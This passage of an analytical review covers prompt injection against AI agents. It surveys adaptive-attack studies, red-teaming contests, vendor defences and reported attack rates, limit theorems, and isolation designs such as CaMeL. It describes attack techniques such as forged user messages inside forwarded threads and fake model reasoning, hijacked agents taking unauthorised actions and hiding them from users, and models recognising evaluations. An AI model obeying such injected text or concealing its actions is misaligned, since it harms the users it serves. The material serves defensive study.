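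In October 2025, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues reported a broader study in *The Attacker Moves Second*. They tested twelve published defences, each against automated attacks that used search or reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from its successes and failures. Their attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the defences, although the original papers had mostly reported rates near zero. For example, attacks on Meta SecAlign succeeded 2% of the time in the original evaluation and 96% of the time in theirs. Their attack on StruQ succeeded in every case.

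The table gives their results for agents built on Gemini 2.5 Pro. The fixed attack is AgentDojo's standard one. In the adaptive attack, a language model proposed new text based on the results of earlier attempts, with up to 800 attempts for each of 80 cases. The last column covers only cases where the attack eventually worked.

| Defence | Ordinary tasks completed | Fixed attack succeeded | Adaptive attack succeeded | Median attempts to first success |
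|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 74% | 30% | 100% | 13 |
| Spotlighting | 75% | 28% | 99% | 14 |
| Sandwiching | 73% | 21% | 95% | 14 |
| PromptGuard (filter) | 72% | 26% | 94% | 21 |
| Model Armor (filter) | 59% | 28% | 90% | 22 |
| Protect AI (filter) | 39% | 15% | 90% | 30 |
| MELON | 58% | 0% | 89% | 20 |
| PIGuard (filter) | 39% | 0% | 71% | 46 |

MELON runs the agent a second time without the user's request and raises an alarm if the agent makes the same tool calls again, because the request cannot have caused them. MELON stopped the fixed attack completely. On another model, Llama 3.3 70B, the adaptive attack succeeded in 76% of cases when the attacker knew nothing about MELON and in 95% when the attacker had a full description of it.

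Spotlighting and sandwiching barely protected Gemini 2.5 Pro from the attack, though they also had little effect on how many ordinary tasks the agent completed. PIGuard gave the most protection, but the agent completed about half as many ordinary tasks with it. PromptGuard made little difference to either the attack or ordinary tasks.

The model matters as well as the defence. The fixed attack never succeeded against GPT-5 Mini, even without a defence. The adaptive attack succeeded in 75% of cases without a defence, 47% with Spotlighting and 49% with PIGuard. Nasr and colleagues conclude that defensive prompts offer no improvement over an undefended model. Their figures for GPT-5 Mini suggest that this conclusion is too strong, though they also report that results varied a lot between runs.

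The researchers also ran a contest with more than 500 participants and $20,000 in prizes. At least one person succeeded in each of the 29 scenarios that both people and the automated search attempted, while the search succeeded in 69% of them. The best individual who tried all 29 succeeded in 75%. Part of the humans' advantage therefore came from having hundreds of people try different ideas on the same target.

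The study was designed to test whether a determined attacker can break each defence, and it gave the attacker generous conditions. In the filter tests, the search had access to the filter's confidence score after each attempt, whereas someone who emails a stranger's assistant normally gets no feedback. These conditions probably explain part of the gap between the 71% attack success rate against PIGuard here and the 8.2% that adaptive attacks reached in *AutoDojo*, although the models and attack methods also differed. Any success rate against PIGuard depends on the attacker and the attacker's budget, so neither figure is definitive.

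### Public contests

Microsoft's LLMail-Inject challenge, which began in December 2024, most closely resembled the example of the email assistant. Participants wrote messages to a simulated assistant, trying to get past defences that included spotlighting and filters and make it send an email its user had not asked for. They could revise a message after it failed, so their attacks were adaptive, as a patient outside attacker's would be.

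A much larger red-teaming contest for agents ran in March and April 2025. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (Zou, Lin and colleagues, 2025) reports about 1.8 million attempts by almost 2,000 people against 22 models in 44 scenarios. More than 62,000 attempts made an agent break its policy, and every model failed at least once on every type of forbidden behaviour. Indirect injections succeeded in 27.1% of sessions, compared with 5.7% for direct attacks by the user. The gap was widest for forbidden actions, where the rates were 36.8% and 4.2%.

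A company that tests its agent only by typing hostile requests into the chat window would miss most of this danger. The percentages are shares of sessions, so they are higher than the figure of about 3.4% that comes from dividing 62,000 by 1.8 million.

Zou and colleagues then replayed 4,700 selected attacks against 19 models. One attack per behaviour caused violations in 20% to 60% of behaviours, depending on the model, and ten per behaviour raised the rate to nearly 100% for most models. These attacks had already worked on some model, so the figures apply to an attacker with a good collection of attacks, not a beginner.

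A successor contest started in late 2025 and focused on indirect injection. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reports that 464 people made 271,588 attempts, of which 8,648 succeeded. Participants had to make the agent carry out a harmful action and, in nearly all scenarios, leave no sign of it in the final answer. In one scenario, the agent marks an email about a contract deadline as read and leaves it out of the summary, so the user doesn't know anything is missing.

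Attack success rates across the 13 models ranged from 0.5% for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. The organisers had asked vendors to switch off their filters, so the rates describe the models alone. Participants also knew the conversation so far and the exact action they had to cause, which real attackers seldom know. Dziemian and colleagues therefore treat the rates as an upper bound for attacks of this kind.

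The second contest used different models and scenarios, required concealment and counted success differently, so its lower rates don't prove that agents became safer. Comparisons between models within each contest are more useful. In both contests, general ability was a poor predictor of resistance to attack. For example, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Kimi K2 scored similarly on a hard science test, but attacks succeeded 8.5% of the time against Gemini and 4.8% against Kimi. The developer's training methods seem to matter more.

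### The arithmetic of repeated attempts

A success rate of 0.5% sounds reassuring until the attacker tries again. If each attempt succeeds independently with probability p, the chance that all k attempts fail is (1 − p) multiplied by itself k times. The chance of at least one success is therefore:

P(at least one success in k attempts) = 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ

With a 1% chance per attempt, 100 attempts give 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 63%.

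| Chance per attempt | 10 attempts | 100 attempts | 1,000 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 1% | 10% | 63% |
| 1% | 10% | 63% | almost 100% |
| 5% | 40% | 99% | almost 100% |

If a defence cuts an attack's chance of success from 1% to 0.1% per attempt, the attacker needs about ten times as many attempts for the same overall chance. That is a serious obstacle if each attempt requires a phone call, but a minor one if it requires an email. The attacker may also send one message to many people's assistants. *AgentCanary* (2026), a framework for testing agents, notes that moderate success rates also add up in ordinary use as agents handle more outside content.

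Real attempts are not independent, so the formula can be far off. In the contest, participants made about 12,000 attempts on Claude Opus 4.5 across 37 scenarios, or roughly 324 per scenario. If every attempt had had the same 0.5% chance of success, at least one would have succeeded in about 80% of the scenarios (1 − 0.995³²⁴ ≈ 0.80). Attacks succeeded in only 13 of the 37, or 35%. Some of the difference is because participants did not spread their attempts evenly, but some scenarios also seem to have been much harder than others, and repeating a kind of attack helps little when it almost never works on the target.

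The US hijacking tests fit this pattern. Repeating the attacks raised the average success rate from 57% to only 80%. If attempts were independent and each succeeded 57% of the time, two attempts would give 82%. The increase was probably smaller because attacks succeeded nearly every time on some tasks and hardly ever on others.

Other dependencies favour the attacker. People learn from failures, and a message that has worked once is far more likely to work again than a new one. Dziemian and colleagues reran successful attacks on the same Claude and GPT models, and at least half worked again. They also found a single template that worked in 21 scenarios and on nine models with small changes. Four people wrote all the attacks in four of the five most widely reusable groups. An average over all participants therefore understates what a skilled attacker can do.

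The odds may also change if a security team notices the failed attempts and blocks the sender, or if the vendor replaces the model. The formula therefore shows why a product shouldn't be judged by one attempt, but it is a poor forecast of when an attack will succeed.

### Current models

The newest models resist human attackers much better than their predecessors did. The contest that Dziemian and colleagues described is now held repeatedly, and the AI developer Reflection's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) lists rounds up to August 2026. In *Scaling Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks with Agent Swarms*, Kurakin, Karande and colleagues (2026) report that attacks replayed from the contest succeed less than 1% of the time against recent Gemini models and some Claude models.

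Kurakin and colleagues at Google DeepMind then built a stronger attacker. Sixteen copies of a model work in eight teams, share notes and improve on each other's best attempts. Together they make up to 320 attempts per scenario. The table shows how often the strongest version, which runs on Gemini 4 Argon, succeeded in 100 scenarios.

| Model under attack | Success within 150 attempts | Success within the full budget |
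|---|---|---|
| Gemini 4 Argon | 13% | 34% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 66% | 90% |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 69% | 94% |
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | 97% | 99% |
| Kimi K3 | 95% | 99% |
| GLM-5.3 | 99% | 99% |
| DeepSeek-V4.1 Flash | 99% | 99% |

Gemini 4 Argon is clearly harder to fool than the others, and the three open models at the bottom had almost no resistance despite their strong general abilities. So the choice of model can matter more than any filter or prompt wording in the earlier experiments.

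The attacker's goals were random, mostly harmless actions, such as recording somebody's blood pressure while the user was booking a tutor, so these percentages are not rates of theft. Kurakin and colleagues chose such goals to test whether a model sticks to its user's instructions, not whether it recognises a crime. They also turned off Google's separate defences against injection. A model would probably be more suspicious of a request to send out passwords. In the original *AgentDojo* experiments, attacks rarely succeeded when the goal was unusually sensitive. But a series of harmless-looking actions can add up to a harmful one.

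Gemini 4 Argon's resistance depended on the strength of the attacking model. It resisted every attempt within the first 150 when weaker Gemini models ran the attack, and its resistance fell to 87% only when the attacker was a copy of itself. A test result can therefore go out of date even if the product stays the same, because attackers will get better models.

Smaller tests from 2026 also found uneven progress:

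- In *When the Spec Sheet Lies* (2026), which tested injections in technical documents, Claude Sonnet 5 had an average attack success rate of 10.7%, compared with 55.8% for the older GPT-4o. Four kinds of attack worked on Claude Sonnet 5 at most 5% of the time, so at least one other kind must have worked more than one time in ten.
- *INFUSE* (2026), a benchmark for agents, had an average success rate of 19.6% across models. GPT-5 did worse, at 26.3%, than the much smaller GPT-5-Nano, at 8.4%. Claude Haiku 4.5 also had a rate of 8.4%, but under attack the share of user tasks it completed fell from 75.0% to 52.6%.
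- *AutoRedClaw* (2026) tested two coding agents on 30 cases. Attacks hijacked Codex, running GPT-5.4, in seven of them and Claude Code, running Claude Sonnet 4.5, in five. Claude Code also completed far fewer of the users' tasks, 36.7% against 70.0%. With so few cases, the difference of two hijackings could easily be chance.

### Imperfect filters as one layer

The guidance and the research agree that none of these controls should be used alone. OWASP, NIST and the six agencies behind the 2026 advice on agents all recommend using filters or training alongside other measures. Nasr and colleagues call filters a useful but limited part of a broader defence, and Kurakin and colleagues advise against relying on the model's own resistance.

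The experiments give less support to the way some guidance presents the layers of defense. OWASP's 2025 list starts with the wording of the system prompt, but similar measures made almost no difference to Gemini 2.5 Pro. OWASP's 2026 rule to assume that attackers will eventually get through fits the evidence better.

Adding more filters is also less effective than it sounds. NIST had warned that a detector may fail on the same attacks as the model it protects. Nasr and colleagues found that their attacks still worked against several filters combined, because successful messages often looked like ordinary business messages. A filter strict enough to catch them would also block a lot of legitimate mail.

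There is still a good case for using an imperfect filter. Many attackers are opportunists who copy a known message and move on if it fails, and filters are best at stopping these fixed attacks. Filters also make a persistent attacker work harder. In the tests on Gemini 2.5 Pro, PIGuard raised the median number of attempts from 13 to 46, and 29% of cases withstood all 800 attempts.

Extra attempts matter most when someone is monitoring the system. Suppose that each attempt independently has a 10% chance of raising an alarm. An attacker who needs 13 attempts stays unnoticed with probability 0.9¹³, or about 25%, while one who needs 46 stays unnoticed less than 1% of the time. A filter therefore makes David C's hope that failed attempts will reveal attackers more realistic, provided that the operator reads the alarms.

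The calculation fails if the attacker can practise elsewhere. Anyone can open an account with a commercial email assistant, send themselves hostile messages until one works, and then send that one to the victim. Practising on a different model may be enough, since attacks that beat Claude Opus 4.5 in the contest worked on other models 44% to 81% of the time. Language models now do much of the search for working attacks, so an extra 33 attempts may take an attacker very little effort.

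A filter's value also depends on how it affects ordinary work. With PIGuard, the assistant completed half as many tasks, and few people would keep an assistant like that. PromptGuard left usefulness almost unchanged and raised the median number of attempts from 13 to 21, a modest gain. The developer of an email assistant could reasonably add a filter like PromptGuard and log what it flags, but should decide what the assistant may read and send as if the filter were not there. Nasr and colleagues left designs that limit the assistant in this way, such as CaMeL, out of their automated tests because most of the selected attacks were bound to fail against them.

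## What AI companies recommend and report about their own defences

A developer who rents a model also relies on its supplier's defences. Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and Anthropic have described how they protect their own products against prompt injection, and some publish attack success rates. These companies see real traffic and can test a model before outsiders have access to it, but they also choose which tests to run and which results to publish.

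### Google

Google published its Secure AI Framework (SAIF) in June 2023, two months before OWASP's first list. Its recommendations to organisations are to extend their existing security to AI, cover AI in threat detection, automate defences, use consistent controls across platforms, adjust those controls based on tests and incidents, and judge each risk in its business context. These are about as general as NIST's risk framework. Google revised SAIF in October 2025 to add guidance on agents.

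In May 2025, *Google’s Approach for Secure AI Agents* (Díaz, Kern and Olive, 2025) named two main risks: rogue actions and the disclosure of sensitive data. It recommends that every agent have clearly defined human controllers, limited powers, and actions and plans that people can observe. Google Cloud splits an agent's powers into agency (what it can do) and scope (where it can do it). For example, an email assistant's agency might include sending mail, with its scope limited to the company's own addresses.

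Díaz and colleagues recommend combining deterministic controls with reasoning-based defences. Deterministic controls are fixed rules in ordinary code, such as a spending limit on an agent that makes purchases. Reasoning-based defences use models to judge whether an input or planned action looks dangerous. The researchers consider neither sufficient alone, because fixed rules can't anticipate every situation and models can be fooled. Google Cloud says the combination can help prevent catastrophic outcomes while keeping agents useful.

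Google's paper describes the company's intentions more than finished products. Willison (2025), in *An Introduction to Google’s Approach to AI Agent Security*, quotes the paper's description of itself as "our aspirational framework for secure AI agents". Shostack + Friends' *Google’s approach to AI Agents*, a review on a blog about threat modelling, treats the paper as a high-level threat model and a generic template. A developer would still have to work out which actions are dangerous in their own product.

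Google describes the layers of defence around its Gemini assistant in more detail. Filters look for injections in emails and files, and Google adds reminders to the prompt to keep the model on the user's task. The software removes suspicious links and images from the output, which stops an injection from sending data out in an image's web address. It also asks the user to confirm risky actions and notifies them when it has blocked something.

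### Microsoft

Microsoft (2025) described in July how it defends against indirect prompt injection. It uses carefully worded system prompts and spotlighting to prevent injections, and a filter called Prompt Shields to detect them. To limit the harm when both fail, it restricts what data an assistant can reach, asks users for consent, and blocks known ways of sending data out. Microsoft distinguishes measures that only make an attack less likely from deterministic ones that rule out a particular outcome. Its research on designs such as FIDES is meant to provide more deterministic measures.

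Microsoft (2026) announced in July that its email security product would detect messages that try to manipulate AI assistants and quarantine those it was most confident about, before an assistant reads them. It switched the feature on by default for customers on certain business plans. In the example of the stranger's email, the filter would act when the email arrives, so it could protect any assistant that reads the mailbox, whichever model the assistant uses, though like any filter it will miss some attacks.

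Microsoft does not expect these layers to stop every attack. Its advice to developers includes "assuming indirect prompt injection is inevitable" and limiting the harm a successful attack can do.

Microsoft's red team, which attacks the company's own products to find weaknesses, drew similar conclusions in January 2025 from testing more than 100 generative AI products. One of its eight lessons was that attackers do not need to compute attacks from a model's internals, the way Zhan and colleagues did, because simpler methods often work. Another was to test the whole application. In one case the weakness was an ordinary software flaw, an outdated video-processing component. The team also concluded that the work of securing AI systems will never be complete. These lessons come from real products, including some that outsiders could not have tested, but they don't include a success rate for any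 defence.

### OpenAI and Anthropic

OpenAI puts much of its effort into training the model. It built an automated attacker called GPT-Red, which learned through self-play to find successful attacks. It then trains its released models to resist the attacks GPT-Red produces. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), a safety report that accompanied the model's release in September, also describes monitoring for misaligned behaviour whenever customers use Astra with tools. OpenAI designed this monitoring to catch a model that misbehaves by itself, but it might also detect an agent that is following a stranger's instructions.

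OpenAI also gives users some of the responsibility. In December 2025 it advised users of its Atlas browser to keep the agent logged out where possible, check confirmation requests carefully, and give specific instructions. It advised against requests such as asking the agent to review the mailbox and do whatever is needed, though this kind of request is what makes an email assistant attractive. The advice fits *AutoDojo*'s finding that attacks succeeded more often when users did not specify the action to take.

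Anthropic likewise combines model training with other layers. *The most exciting line was buried in a system card*, a blog post by the software vendor ClawSouls, quotes Boris Cherny, who leads work on Anthropic's coding agent Claude Code. Cherny lists the model's own alignment, probes that look for prompt injections, and Auto Mode, a setting in which Claude Code decides which actions can proceed without the user's approval. With all three in place, Cherny says, the attack success rate "drops to ~0". Anthropic had been more cautious about its browser agent in November 2025, when it considered even a 1% attack success rate a meaningful risk and said that no browser agent was immune.

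### Measured results

Google DeepMind's *Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections*, from May 2025, describes an early attempt by a large developer to test its own model against adaptive attacks. Google DeepMind simulated conversations in which Gemini had access to a user's private information and read content that an attacker had written. An attack succeeded if Gemini called a tool that sent the information to the attacker. Automated attackers kept rewriting the attacker's text according to how Gemini responded.

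Google DeepMind (2025) reports that defences such as spotlighting cut the success rate of basic attacks but were much less effective against attacks that adapted to them. The company then trained Gemini on examples of successful injections, in which the correct response was to follow the user's original request. This made the model harder to manipulate without noticeably reducing its ability at ordinary tasks. The company did not consider the model immune, and described its aim as making attacks harder and more expensive. Nasr and colleagues later tested an adaptive attack on Gemini 2.5 Pro with no added defence, and it succeeded in every case.

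By 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI were publishing much more detailed figures in their system cards. The table lists some of these alongside the result for Gemini 4 Argon from Kurakin and colleagues at Google DeepMind.

| Model | Setting | Attempts | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Coding, without safeguards | 200 | 0% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Graphical interface, without safeguards | 1 | 17.8% |
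| Claude Opus 4.6 | Graphical interface, without safeguards | 200 | 78.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Graphical interface, with safeguards | 200 | 57.1% |
| Claude Fable 5 | Coding | 200 per scenario | 0.41% |
| Claude Opus 5 | Gray Swan's indirect injection test | 15 | 2.0% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | OpenAI's indirect injection tests | Average per query | 3.77% |
| GPT-6 Astra | OpenAI's indirect injection tests | Average per query | 0.21% |
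| Gemini 4 Argon | Agents using tools, without Google's separate defences | Up to 320 per scenario | 34% |

#### Anthropic's results by setting

VentureBeat reports attack results for Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic released in February 2026. The attacks never succeeded in a restricted coding environment, but when the model used extended thinking and operated software through a graphical interface, more than three-quarters of them had succeeded by the 200th attempt. Anthropic's safeguards reduced that rate by about a quarter. A company that read only the coding result would badly underestimate the risk of letting the model operate a desktop computer.

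If each attempt in the graphical interface had an independent 17.8% chance of success, eight attempts would have been enough to reach 79% (1 − 0.822⁸). The attackers needed up to 200, so some scenarios must have been much harder than others. The contest results for Claude Opus 4.5 followed the same pattern.

Anthropic's June card reported an attack success rate in coding of 0.41% for Claude Fable 5 and 2.09% for Claude Opus 4.8, according to Digital Applied (2026). The attacker was adaptive and had 200 attempts per scenario. Opus 4.8 resisted attacks in coding less well than the older Opus 4.6 had in February. Anthropic may have made the test harder in between, which would be good practice but would make it hard to compare rates between cards.

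For Claude Opus 5, released in July, Anthropic reported that no attack succeeded in 129 browser scenarios. The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* describes the model as nearly immune in Anthropic's own software. This is a very good result, but 129 scenarios can't establish a rate of zero. If they were a random sample of the attacks that users face, an attack success rate of 2.3% would produce no successes in 129 trials about 5% of the time (0.977¹²⁹ ≈ 0.05). The scenarios are also not a random sample, because future attackers will write messages that nobody has tested.

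The Decoder also reports results from Gray Swan, a security firm that develops automated attacks and tests. Within 15 attempts, Gray Swan's attacks succeeded 2.0% of the time against Opus 5 and 5.5% against Opus 4.8. These rates are low, but an attacker who can send emails can make more than 15 attempts.

#### OpenAI's automated attacker

OpenAI's main results depend on how good GPT-Red is at attacking. OpenAI tested it on a private copy of the scenarios from the late-2025 contest on indirect injection. Against GPT-5.1, GPT-Red succeeded in 84% of scenarios and human red-teamers in 13%. The scenarios and goals differed from those in GPT-Red's training, so it had not merely memorised the answers.

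GPT-Red also attacked a real AI agent that ran a vending machine in OpenAI's office. According to The Hacker News (2026), it practised in a simulation and then achieved all three of its goals against the real agent. It cut the price of an expensive item to $0.50, ordered a new $100 item for the same price, and cancelled another customer's order. GPT-Red did not have full information about the agent's model or the software around it, which makes the test more realistic than many benchmarks.

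OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra card reports that the share of attacks that fail rose from 96.23% to 99.79%. The share that succeed therefore fell from 3.77% to 0.21%, or by a factor of about 18. TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* gives rates of 3.32% and 2.94% for two other versions of GPT-5.6, Terra and Luna, and cautions that none of these figures is the probability of a breach in real use.

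Customers who use another model from the same family may get less protection. Cross (2026), in *GPT-6 Sol Scores 97.13% on Indirect Injection Defense*, reports a score equivalent to a 2.87% attack success rate for GPT-6 Sol. If the tests are the same, indirect attacks succeed nearly 14 times as often against GPT-6 Sol as against GPT-6 Astra, although both models resisted 99.99% of direct attacks. Results for direct attacks are therefore a poor guide to the security of an assistant that reads outside content.

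OpenAI uses GPT-Red in both training and testing, so a low attack success rate could partly mean that the model has learned to resist GPT-Red's style of attack. Another attacker might find weaknesses that GPT-Red misses. OpenAI addressed this problem in its fixed jailbreak tests for Astra by taking half the prompts from an attacker it had not used in training.

An early version of GPT-Red found an attack that imitates the model's private reasoning in a user's message, so that the model treats the attacker's text as its own thoughts. The Hacker News reports that this attack worked more than 95% of the time on GPT-5.1 and less than 10% of the time on GPT-5.6 Sol. Training with automated attackers can clearly help a company fix a weakness it has found, but this attack still sometimes worked on GPT-5.6 Sol even though OpenAI already knew about it.

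### Why the rates rarely compare

OpenAI's 0.21% for Astra and the 2.0% for Claude Opus 5 on Gray Swan's test are not a sound basis for ranking the two models, because the attackers, scenarios and counting methods differ. OpenAI averages over individual queries, while the Gray Swan figure allows 15 attempts. If attempts were independent, a rate of 0.21% per attempt would become about 3.1% after 15 (1 − 0.9979¹⁵), which would make Astra look slightly worse than Opus 5.

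Even within one test, the meaning of a small percentage depends on whether it counts attempts or scenarios. If the 0.41% for Claude Fable 5 is a share of individual attempts, and attempts are independent, an attacker who used all 200 attempts would succeed in about 56% of scenarios. If it is a share of scenarios, the attacker would succeed in fewer than one in 200. A buyer needs to know which the company counted before using the figure.

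Results are also easy to confuse because some, such as the one for Gemini 4 Argon, describe the model alone, while others describe a finished product with safeguards like filters and approval steps. The product result is more useful to someone who buys that product, and the result for the model alone is more useful to a developer who will build the surrounding software. Companies also choose different goals for the attacker, and models recognise some goals as attacks more readily than others.

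OpenAI dropped two older prompt injection tests because recent models passed nearly everything in them. Those tests were no longer useful for measuring progress, but dropping them makes it harder to compare results across several generations of models. OpenAI also notes that its scores for older models may come from later versions of those models, so they may differ from the scores it published at launch.

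Newer models do not always resist attacks better. Mowshowitz (2026), in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, reports that OpenAI found jailbreak resistance had declined in some respects in GPT-6.2, released in November 2026, and adjusted how the models refuse high-risk requests. Jailbreaks differ from indirect injection, but the decline is a reason for developers to repeat their own tests after changing models. Mowshowitz also reports that GPT-6.2 Astra showed more signs than its predecessor of recognising when it was being evaluated. A model that recognises a simulated attack might resist it more carefully than a real one, which would make the published attack success rates too low.

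### Tests by outsiders

Gray Swan's tests are the closest thing to a shared measure, because both Anthropic and OpenAI use them. Anthropic reported in June 2026 that Claude Mythos 5 had the lowest rate of successful attacks so far on Gray Swan's benchmark, though its overall resistance to attacks on agents was roughly the same as that of earlier models. Because Gray Swan designs the test, AI companies have less freedom to pick favourable scenarios. But they still decide whether to publish the results, and Gray Swan works with the companies whose models it tests.

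Companies have less control over public contests and the US government's hijacking tests, but these cover only some models and settings and can go out of date within months. Academic researchers can test any publicly available model, but they usually can't see how a company's filters work or switch them off to measure each layer's contribution. Anthropic's figures with and without safeguards are valuable because outsiders would struggle to produce them.

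Outside researchers have also attacked complete products. Willison (2026) wrote in September about work on breaking Claude Code's Auto Mode with Opus 5, two months after the model's release. Willison noted that Anthropic was putting "a great deal of faith" in Auto Mode as protection against prompt injection and had recently made it the default. The result shows that attacks could succeed despite the "~0" in Anthropic's tests, but not that they often do.

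The companies' evidence is strongest for changes measured on a single, well-described test. It is reasonable to believe that Astra resists GPT-Red far better than GPT-5.6 Sol did, and that Opus 5 is harder to fool than Opus 4.8. The evidence is weaker on how often a particular customer's assistant will fail, which depends on the customer's tools, data and attackers. Data from real traffic could help estimate this, but the published rates come from constructed tests.

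### Whether prompt injection can be solved

In their formal documents, the companies largely agree with governments and academics that nobody can yet eliminate prompt injection. OpenAI accepted in December 2025 that it may never be fully solved, according to The Decoder. Microsoft calls it inevitable, and Google DeepMind does not claim that training makes a model immune. The NCSC said much the same in December 2025. The companies' agreement with academic research is not entirely independent, because Nasr and colleagues include researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind.

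Announcements of new models can overstate test results. A test with 129 scenarios can't support the headline that Opus 5 "may have solved" prompt injection in browsers. OpenAI's figures do support its more modest claim that Astra is its "most robust model to prompt injection to date".

The sharper disagreement is about what people should do while the problem remains. The six government agencies would keep agents to low-risk tasks, and David C would rule out some uses of LLMs. The companies sell agents that read private mail, operate browsers and change code, and argue that enough layers of defence can make these uses acceptable. The falling attack success rates they report support that argument for many everyday tasks. But for an assistant with access to a law firm's confidential files, even a rate of 0.21% per attempt could be too high, and the firm would need to limit what the assistant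 can do after an attack succeeds.

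## Designs that limit what a fooled model can do

A law firm that cannot accept even a small attack success rate could build its assistant so that a fooled model does little harm. Researchers have published and tested designs for this since 2025. The firm could instead wait for a model that always separates instructions from data, but several mathematical results suggest that the wait may be very long.

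### Limits on separating instructions from data

A model turns each token into a list of numbers, its embedding, before doing anything else with it. The word "send" gets the same embedding in a system prompt as in a stranger's email. Later layers add information about context, so the model can often work out where a piece of text came from. Pant, Lohani and Kumar (2026), in *On the Inseparability of Instructions and Data in Shared-Embedding Sequence Models*, show that it can't always do so if some internal states could have come from either source. When trusted and untrusted text are equally common, the lowest possible error rate is:

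error = ½ × (1 − TV)

The total variation distance (TV) measures how much the two sets of states differ. It ranges from 0, when they are identical, to 1, when they never overlap. With a TV of 0.9, even the best possible detector would be wrong 5% of the time.

Training also cannot guarantee that a model will treat every version of a message the same way when it decides whether to call a tool. An attacker can write the same message in endless ways, for example in another language, with look-alike characters or with a meaningless string at the end, and training covers only a finite number of them.

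This result is narrower than the paper's word "impossible" suggests. For the later layers, Pant and colleagues assume the overlap and support it with measurements on one small model. Their proof also concludes that the model fails on some unseen version of a message, but a gap in training shows only that nobody can guarantee success. In their test, two small models refused the harmful request in all five attacks. Most importantly for developers, the theorem does not cover systems in which something outside the model decides which tool calls go ahead.

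The theorem also doesn't cover models that keep instructions and data apart by construction. *ASIDE* (2025) describes an early attempt, which rotates the embeddings of data so that the same word has a different representation in an email than in an instruction. Models built this way scored better on tests of separation. Falling outside the theorem doesn't make them secure, since a model can distinguish instructions from data and still act on text it should treat as data.

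Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian (2026), in *AI Agents May Always Fall for Prompt Injections*, make an argument that also applies to whole systems. Suppose an email asks for a travel refund and says that the department head has approved it. If the agent cannot check the approval, it cannot tell a genuine email from a forged one, so it must pay the refund with the same probability p in either case. It then wrongly pays a forged request with probability p and wrongly refuses a genuine one with probability 1 − p, so reducing one error increases the other by the same amount. Replacing the model with ordinary program code would not help, because the code would have the same information.

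A lookup in the finance system would help because it would make the two emails distinguishable. Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian acknowledge that their theorem does not prove such pairs always exist. They expect such pairs to become more common as agents work with less supervision, which seems plausible for an assistant that deals with strangers.

They also tested how well a model judges such claims. An automated attacker that knew the system prompt wrote emails to an assistant running on Claude Sonnet 4.6, whose user had authorised it only to read. The emails got the assistant to send a message in 96.7% of 150 scenarios, compared with 0.67% for unoptimised emails. The most common trick was to forge an earlier message from the user inside a forwarded thread. The best emails, unchanged, also worked on GPT-5.4 in 63.3% of cases.

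Other limit theorems concern filters and apply to even fewer systems. Bhatt, Munshi and colleagues (2026), in *The Defense Trilemma*, consider software that rewrites prompts before the model reads them. If it leaves every safe prompt unchanged and gives similar prompts similar rewrites, it must also leave some borderline prompts unchanged, so it cannot make every output strictly safe. The theorem does not cover blocklists, filters that reject prompts outright, or checks on the output. *On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment* (2025) proves, under a cryptographic assumption, that for some models every filter much faster than the model misses some harmful prompts. None of these results stops a developer from removing the sending tool.

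### Patterns that keep hostile text away from decisions

Beurer-Kellner, Buesser and colleagues (2025) base the six patterns in *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections* on the principle that once an agent has read untrusted text, that text must have no way to trigger a consequential action. They doubt that a general-purpose agent can be reliably secure with current models, so each pattern limits the tasks an agent can do in exchange for protection.

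Willison proposed the best-known of these, the dual-model pattern, in 2023. It uses two models and a piece of ordinary software:

1. A privileged model reads the user's request and can call tools, but never sees untrusted text.
2. When the task involves such text, the privileged model asks a quarantined model to process it. The quarantined model has no tools.
3. The software stores the quarantined model's answer under a label such as `$VAR1`, and the privileged model sees only the label.
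4. If the privileged model asks to send `$VAR1` to somebody, the software inserts the real text at the last moment.

An instruction hidden in an email can therefore fool the quarantined model, but it never reaches the model that chooses the actions.

| Pattern | How it works | What hostile text can still do |
|---|---|---|
| Action selector | The model picks from a fixed list of actions and never sees their results | Very little, unless it is in the user's own request |
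| Plan then execute | The model fixes its list of tool calls before it reads any outside data | Change what goes into those calls, such as the body of an email |
| Map-reduce | A separate model reads each document and returns a restricted answer, such as yes or no | Get its own document misjudged |
| Dual model | A model without tools reads the untrusted text | Corrupt the text that this model returns |
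| Code then execute | The model writes a whole program in advance, which calls tools and quarantined models | Corrupt the values that the program handles |
| Context minimisation | The software removes the user's prompt before the model writes its final answer | Influence any step before the removal |

In the recruiter's tool, map-reduce would stop a sentence in one CV from lowering another candidate's score. The same sentence could still raise the score of the candidate who wrote it, so the pattern doesn't help much if that is the attack the company fears.

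### The hostile email in CaMeL

CaMeL, published by researchers from Google and ETH Zurich in March 2025, turns the code-then-execute pattern into a full system. Its successor, *CaMeLoT* (2026), describes how CaMeL works. A planning model reads only the user's request and writes a program in a restricted form of Python. An interpreter, which is ordinary software, runs the program and makes the tool calls. Quarantined models extract information from untrusted text. The interpreter attaches tags called capabilities to every value and checks them before each tool call against policies the developer wrote in Python.

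Suppose the user asks the email assistant to answer the newest message using information from the mailbox. The planning model might write this program:

```
message  = read_newest_email()
question = quarantined_model("What does the sender want to know?", message)
found    = search_mailbox(question)
reply    = quarantined_model("Answer the question", question, found)
send_email(to=message.sender, body=reply)
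```

Separating the two models is not enough if the attacker sends the message and uses hidden text in it to ask for a confidential file. The hidden text cannot add or reorder the program's steps, but it can make the quarantined model report that the sender wants to know about the confidential file. The search then finds the file, the reply quotes it, and the program sends the reply to the attacker as planned.

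The tags are meant to catch this. If the developer's policy lets the assistant email a text only to people already allowed to read everything in it, the interpreter refuses the last call because the file's tag does not list the stranger.

| What the hidden text attempts | What happens |
|---|---|
| Forward the mailbox in an extra step | Blocked, because the program has no such step |
| Send the reply to a different address | Blocked, because the program takes the address from the sender field |
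| Make the search return a confidential file | The search runs, but the policy blocks the reply |
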